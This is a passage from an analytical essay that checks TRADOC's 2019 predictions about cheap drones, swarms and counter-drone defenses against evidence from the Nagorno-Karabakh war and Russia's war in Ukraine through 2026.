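Ukraine's interception rate has since partly recovered. In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of jet-powered drones and neutralized 91 percent of other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). It did not shoot down the other 255 jets. By 6 December the rate against jets was 80 percent, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation for us". These figures come from the Ukrainian military, and a month and a week are not strictly comparable, but an improvement from 66 to 80 percent would mean that the share of jets getting through fell by two-fifths.

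Guns are still used to defend against drones. Ukraine's October list of contributors to that defense includes mobile fire groups, which drive out to shoot at drones, along with fighter aircraft, surface-to-air missiles and drone operators. Lasers and microwaves are not on the list.

Lasers nevertheless entered service sooner than TRADOC's dates suggested. *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide from drones* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that a Pentagon guide published in September 2026 lists lasers, jammers and interceptors in the American inventory. TRADOC had placed lasers in a period that starts nine years later. Their presence in the inventory does not prove that they work well in combat. Casey doubted that lasers were ready for rapid deployment because they need a lot of electricity, lose focus in dust and are more fragile than a machine gun.

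Goldstein's principle that no single system would be enough has held up well. *Project Flytrap shows there's no 'silver bullet' for countering drones* (Army Times, 2025) reports that Army leaders repeated the point after an exercise called Project Flytrap. Goldstein's prediction was a safe one, though, and it does not tell a commander which combination to buy. His warning about unfamiliar drones was more useful. Russia's jet-powered drones were a new threat to a defense that had been working well a month earlier.

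### Protection for small units

Kallenborn's proposal for the fire team gained support quickly. In February 2021 the head of the Pentagon's counter-drone effort wanted every soldier to know how to help stop a swarm, according to The Washington Times (2021). Watling and Bronk later called for every platoon to be able to detect drones and to have electronic countermeasures against them, in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*. They also proposed giving companies more capable passive sensors and adapting existing remote-controlled guns to fire at drones.

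Casey made a similar case in the article the Army published in December 2025, though the argument is his own and not Army policy. He thought the Army would never have enough specialized units to protect everyone. Even if every Avenger carried an excellent laser, there would be too few to cover the combat units, let alone the supply units behind them. He concluded that each platoon had to defend itself, preferably without extra vehicles or crews.

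He proposed using CROWS, a remote-controlled weapon mount that the Army already has on many vehicles. It has daylight and thermal cameras and a laser rangefinder. New software would recognize a drone, send its position to other nearby guns and open fire, while a soldier supervised and could intervene. This would address the bottleneck in the earlier example, because a person would no longer have to deal with each drone in turn.

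The article opens with a fictional battle in which a company's guns destroy dozens of drones in under two minutes, which illustrates the idea but is not evidence that it would work. Casey acknowledged that the Army had no .50 caliber airburst ammunition, which would make hits more likely. His plan also leaves little time to correct a mistake. In the story, a sergeant briefly wonders whether the drones are friendly. He has only just noticed that they are in the wrong place when his gun classifies them as a threat and opens fire. Robert Sadowski's 2017 promise that people would control decisions to kill does not directly cover shooting at a machine, but a gun that fires at the wrong drone could still endanger people nearby.

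In 2025 Pettyjohn and Campbell found that the United States had not developed suitable defenses for units on the move or fielded enough handheld equipment for infantry on foot. Stassis (2026) reported in *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say* that by October 2026 counter-drone systems were among the "new basics" for soldiers of the Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment.

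The Marine Corps has also begun to equip its squads, each of which contains several fire teams, against small drones. *Marine Corps releases roadmap for infantry in drone-covered world* (Schogol, 2026) reported in August that the Corps had fielded more than 80 sets of equipment that let a squad jam and destroy them. The Corps had also bought 400,000 rifle rounds that each split into five projectiles after firing. Lieutenant General Jay Bargeron, the Marines' deputy commandant for plans, still described the defense of squads, platoons and companies against one-way attack drones as perhaps "one of the biggest holes in our swing".

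## Did the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine bring the mass and the swarms they described?

Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh on 27 September 2020, eleven days after the initiative's panel on drones and less than a year after TRADOC published its pamphlet. Armenians had held the territory, which lies inside Azerbaijan, since a ceasefire in 1994. Azerbaijan won in 44 days with heavy use of Turkish and Israeli drones. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 provided a longer and much larger test.

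### What the initiative's writers made of Nagorno-Karabakh

The second part of the blog's post "Insights from the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict in 2020" called the war "a combat proving ground" where the countries backing each side could test weapons and concepts, according to Small Wars Journal's *TRADOC Mad Scientist Library* (2021). Turkey's role in the war makes that description plausible. *What the United States Military Can Learn from the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Thomas, Jamison and colleagues, 2021) reported doubts that Azerbaijani crews could have mastered their newly delivered Turkish TB2 drones in time, and concluded that Turkey had probably helped with the attacks.

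John Antal, a retired Army colonel and author, gave the initiative's most popular account of the Nagorno-Karabakh war. The Convergence's *Top Attack* (2021) lists ten lessons from an interview with him. He thought sensors now mattered more than the weapons they guided, and that Armenian troops had about seven seconds to react to a strike from above. He said camouflage was no longer enough and armies needed "masking", which meant using every available method to make themselves hard to target. He also argued that drones had given Azerbaijan a fairly cheap substitute for an air force, and that anyone able to buy them might gain control of the air. The Convergence's *Sooner Than We Think* reports that Antal gave more than 108 presentations on changing methods of warfare in one year, and calls his podcast and blog post the initiative's "best-selling" items.

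None of the ten lessons mentions a swarm. Antal based his advice to strike first on an attack that people had planned step by step. Azerbaijan converted old An-2 biplanes to fly without crews and sent them low toward the Armenian lines. When Armenian air defenses switched on their radars and fired, they gave away their positions, and TB2s and loitering munitions flying higher destroyed them. Thomas and her co-authors compared this to American tactics in Vietnam, where one aircraft drew fire so that another could attack whoever was shooting.

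Master Sergeant Daniel Nasereddine made the most urgent argument in *The Dawn of the Loitering Munitions Era* (2021), which won a writing contest that the initiative ran with the Army's Sergeants Major Academy. He compared loitering munitions to the machine gun. European armies had bought machine guns and watched them kill men in close formation for some 30 years, yet they still began the First World War with much of their old drill. Israel's Harpy, which he considered the first modern loitering munition, appeared in the late 1980s, so by 2020 armies had had about as long to notice it. He found no mention of loitering munitions in the Army's main protection manual, and wrote that its combat training centers did not simulate drone attacks.

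Nasereddine's case for new training is stronger than his claim that existing defenses could not cope. He described Armenia's air defenses as fully functional, but Thomas and her co-authors cite an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that found most of them obsolete. The TB2s flew too high for the older systems to reach, and the better systems arrived late and in small numbers. Ukraine has since stopped most of Russia's Shaheds, partly with ordinary guns and missiles. His warning that loitering munitions "do not belong in the same category" as other airborne threats seems too strong, though they badly strain ordinary air defenses.

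Ian Sullivan, who by 2024 was TRADOC's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, argued in the post comparing Azerbaijan's drones with English longbows that modernization "STILL Means More than Materiel". Events before the war support him. According to European Security & Defence (2021), Armenia knew that Turkey was training Azerbaijani drone crews but did not react in time. Antal also included training, organization and leadership in his first lesson.

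These writers changed the forecast's timing more than its content. TRADOC had placed the contest between cheap and expensive systems after 2035, whereas Nasereddine wrote that the weapons "are here today". But he described loitering munitions as still heading toward swarming, and called the 2019 attack by many drones at once on a Saudi oil refinery at Abqaiq "a precursor to swarming". TRADOC changed its official forecast less, keeping the pamphlet's basic tenets in 2021.

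### How much the drones decided in 2020

Thomas and her co-authors wrote that unmanned platforms inflicted nearly all the damage in the Nagorno-Karabakh war, for the first time in recorded history. Six days in, Azerbaijan said it had knocked out 39 air-defense systems, about 250 armored vehicles and about 250 artillery pieces. These figures came from the winning side, which was also publishing hundreds of strike videos. Such videos may overstate the drones' share of the damage, because drones film what they hit and artillery strikes usually go unfilmed. Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, complained that most articles on the subject gave opinions without data.

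Lieutenant General Stephen Fogarty, the head of Army Cyber Command, disputed the idea that Azerbaijan won mainly through drones. He pointed out that Azerbaijan first had to find its targets and blind or disable the defenses electronically, as Breaking Defense (2021) reported. Armenia's Russian-made Polye-21 jammers also disrupted Azerbaijani drones, though only for four days.

Casualties suggest that there was also heavy ground fighting. TRADOC later estimated 2,800 Armenian deaths and about 3,400 Azerbaijani losses, though the second figure may include more than deaths. Small Azerbaijani teams had slipped behind Armenian lines before the attack, and they directed artillery and seized ground after drones had opened gaps in the defenses.

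An analysis for Russia Matters called the drones "an evolution more so than a revolution" in air power, because aircraft have long been devastating against ground forces with poor air defenses. That seems fair, since the drones did what attack aircraft would have done, at less risk to the attacker. It also fits the losses described in CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, which included T-72 tanks and S-300 air-defense systems.

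The war was also a poor test of whether cheap forces beat expensive ones, because the richer and better-equipped side won. Azerbaijan spent nearly $29 billion on its military between 2006 and 2019, while Armenia spent roughly $6 billion. Nasereddine noted that large armed drones cost millions of dollars each, and that firing a million-dollar missile at one makes economic sense.

### Cheap drones in very large numbers

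The war in Ukraine gave much clearer evidence of mass. Early in the invasion, Russia used a limited number of Orlan-10 drones to find targets for its artillery, according to TRADOC's *Operational Environment 2024-2034*, published in August 2024. Ukrainian civilians helped the armed forces adapt commercial drones to find and attack Russian troops. Both sides then added drones until they had what TRADOC called "constellations" of them over and behind the front.

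Drones had become something that armies use up, much like artillery shells. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* puts Ukraine's total at 1.5 million drones and reports that Ukraine loses many of them. For comparison, TRADOC estimated that Russia had increased its artillery ammunition production to about 3 million rounds a year.

Drones in these numbers have to cost much less than the ones Nasereddine had in mind. He called loitering munitions inexpensive, but put the price of an American Switchblade at about $70,000 and a modern Harpy at $300,000. At the Switchblade's price, 1.5 million drones would cost $105 billion. Ukraine built up its drone numbers largely through small workshops, volunteers and commercial parts.

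FPV drones and Shaheds produce mass in different ways. An FPV drone usually has its own pilot, who can lose one and fly another soon afterward. An army can therefore use up enormous numbers of them without ever having many in the air at once, because it has a limited number of trained crews. This wears an enemy down over months, but it doesn't necessarily saturate a defense the way the salvo model describes.

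A Shahed normally flies to a target that its crew programmed before launch, so Russia can send hundreds in one night. Ukraine counted an average of about 209 Shahed-type drones a day in October 2026. An attack of that size can overwhelm a defense even if the drones don't communicate with each other. Russia has used drones that mostly follow preset instructions to achieve much of the saturation that TRADOC expected from swarms.

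### Cheap drones against costly equipment

TRADOC counted 3,197 Russian main battle tanks lost by July 2024, more than Russia's active inventory at the start of the invasion, along with 6,160 other armored fighting vehicles. It attributed Ukraine's success to FPV drones, antitank missiles and portable air-defense missiles combined with artillery, so drones cannot be credited with all of these losses. A drone often finds the tank that an artillery shell then hits, and a count of destroyed tanks does not show how much each contributed.

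The effect on Russian tactics is better evidence. According to TRADOC, losses to FPV drones and drone-directed artillery forced some Russian units to give up armored assaults and attack on foot. An expensive vehicle loses much of its value when its owner keeps it away from the front, even if nobody destroys it. The change harmed the infantry, who made what TRADOC called "human wave" attacks on entrenched Ukrainian positions.

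Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, showed an extreme difference in cost between drones and their targets. Ukraine's security service launched more than 100 small drones from trucks near air bases deep inside Russia. The service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while conservative counts put the number of bombers destroyed at a dozen or more, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. If the true number was 12, Ukraine used at least eight drones for each bomber destroyed, which still cost far less than the bomber. The operation depended on surprise and on agents who got the trucks close to the bases, so other forces could not repeat it just by buying the same drones.

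### Drones that coordinate themselves

Spiderweb was a mass attack but probably not a swarm, because people still largely directed the drones. Scientific American counts drones as a swarm once they no longer need continuous steering and can identify targets for themselves. By that test, a hundred drones that each searched for targets alone would qualify. The definitions that Scharre and Kallenborn used also require the drones to act as a group.

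Software from Swarmer, a company with Ukrainian roots, does produce groups of that kind. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukraine had used it in attacks for much of the preceding year. Analysts called these attacks the first known routine use of swarms in combat, according to To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, which carries the report. The information came from a senior Ukrainian officer and the company, which has an interest in being seen as first.

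In a typical attack, a reconnaissance drone maps the route to a trench. Bomber drones then decide among themselves which will strike first and when. Each bomber is a large quadcopter that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along the trench. The drones communicate with each other over short distances, which makes them less vulnerable to jamming than drones that rely on a distant operator. Swarmer said a person still approves the strikes.

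The groups were small. One officer's unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and other units had sent up to eight, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). Swarmer had tested groups of 25 and was preparing to test 100. Three drones were fewer than either side flew in the 2017 mock battle in California, and far fewer than the 250 robots DARPA had planned for. But Ukraine's drones carried real bombs against an enemy trying to stop them.

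The reduction in crew was also modest with so few drones. The software cut the crew from nine people to three (a planner, a navigator and an operator), which was still one person for each of the three drones in the air. With 25 drones, the same crew would control about eight each, so most of the benefit Scharre described in 2017 would come only with larger groups. Early missions overloaded the communications network, a problem critics of large swarms had expected.

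By 2025 autonomy was also appearing in drones that worked alone. *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted news report, describes a Ukrainian pilot who aimed a Bumblebee drone at a building and then handed control to its software. The drone lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the building. This kind of autonomy is useful against jamming but requires no coordination between drones. It may be easier to spread through an army because each drone needs only its own camera and computer.

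Ukraine has also automated some coordination at a higher level. TRADOC described Ukrainian forces automatically assigning each target to the nearest weapon able to hit it. This can give a commander some of the benefits of a swarm, because the force shares information and avoids sending everything at one target. Unlike in a swarm, the decisions come from a command network, so an enemy who disrupts the network can disrupt the whole force.

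The figures for Swarmer date from September 2025, and its groups may have become larger and more numerous since then. But Russia's most effective new drone in the summer of 2026 was a faster, jet-powered Shahed, and interceptor drones stopped many of the older Shaheds. So far, speed and price have changed the air war over Ukraine more than coordination among drones has.

### Machines on land and at sea

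Uncrewed machines have spread beyond the air. Russian engineers used small ground robots to check Ukrainian buildings for explosives in August 2022, and Russia may have used an uncrewed boat against a bridge between Ukraine and Moldova in February 2023. Neither case involved a swarm, and the second is less certain because TRADOC based its report on social media.

Ukraine's attacks on occupied Crimea came closer to what the pamphlet described. Ukraine combined aerial drones, uncrewed boats, cruise missiles and anti-ship missiles to saturate Russian defenses from the air and sea at the same time, then struck airfields, ports, bridges and air-defense systems. But TRADOC described people integrating these weapons into one operation, and did not indicate that the drones and boats divided tasks among themselves.

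Swarms that operate in more than one domain, such as air and ground, were still only planned in 2025. Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) reported that Swarmer hoped to combine attack drones with wheeled robots carrying grenade launchers. Its software could work with almost any machine, which might let an army build a mixed swarm from equipment it already owned. Ground robots would add difficulties because they have to get past mud, rubble and ditches that drones fly over.

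### What TRADOC revised in 2024

*New operational environment study focuses on large-scale combat operations* (Melling and Pettigrew, 2024) describes TRADOC's 2024 assessment as "a complete update" to the 2019 pamphlet. The pamphlet covered the period "through 2050" (Inside Defense, *TRADOC pamphlet on 'the operational environment and the changing character of warfare'*, 2019). The update covered only the next ten years and concentrated on large wars between well-equipped armies.

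The biggest change was in timing. In 2019 TRADOC placed the competition between "finders" and "hiders" after 2035, but in 2024 it described that competition as part of modern war. It also wrote that cheap, simple systems were increasingly able to damage or destroy "high-value, exquisite platforms". In 2019 it had forecast both developments for the middle of the century.

TRADOC's update also said that mass and precision "complement one another", whereas the pamphlet had described commanders choosing along a scale between the two. TRADOC now expected an advantage for whoever could field masses of low-cost precision munitions while protecting their supplies. FPV drones are a good example, because the pilot's aim makes each one accurate and they are cheap enough to buy in large numbers.

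Swarms almost disappeared from the official account, perhaps because TRADOC assumed that revolutionary changes in technology were unlikely to affect large wars before 2034. The update mentions them once, as something China hopes artificial intelligence will help it use. Five years earlier, TRADOC had put swarms first among the possible game changers for roughly the same period. Guest writers continued to discuss the subject on the initiative's blog, where *Expendable Drones* (Bitterman, Annett and Giordano, 2025) described the growing threat from uncrewed machines combined with AI.

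The update also supports the objection that older weapons still decide much of the fighting. It found that "fires", the Army's term for artillery, rockets and missiles, had caused the most casualties in Ukraine. Russia was firing 20,000 artillery rounds a day in late 2022, and 5,000 a day after Ukraine began attacking its supply routes and depots. Minefields covered by artillery caused heavy Ukrainian losses, and TRADOC stressed that an army still had to hold the ground it took. The casualty finding dates from 2024, when drones were already guiding many of the shells, and it may no longer be true because drones have continued to multiply.

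DAIO's *Beware the Hype*, which compares the wars in Ukraine, Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, warns against exaggerating any single element of them. The warning applies to artillery as much as to drones. It also applies to the word "swarm", which can make an ordinary attack by many drones look like the coordinated attack that was forecast.

| Claim | Horizon given in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
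| Armies would use cheap drones in very large numbers | By mid-century | Ukraine had 1.5 million drones by 2025, and Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October 2026. |
| Cheap drones would threaten costly equipment | 2035 to 2050 | Drones helped drive Russian armor back from the front by 2024 and destroyed at least a dozen bombers in June 2025. Artillery and missiles share the credit for tank losses. |
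| Drones would coordinate themselves | Possible before 2035 | Ukraine was using small swarms routinely by September 2025, usually of three drones and at most eight. Most drones still had a pilot or a preset target. |
| Swarms would also operate on land and at sea | By mid-century | Both sides used ground robots or uncrewed boats, and Ukraine combined boats with aerial drones. People planned the attacks, and mixed swarms remained an ambition in 2025. |
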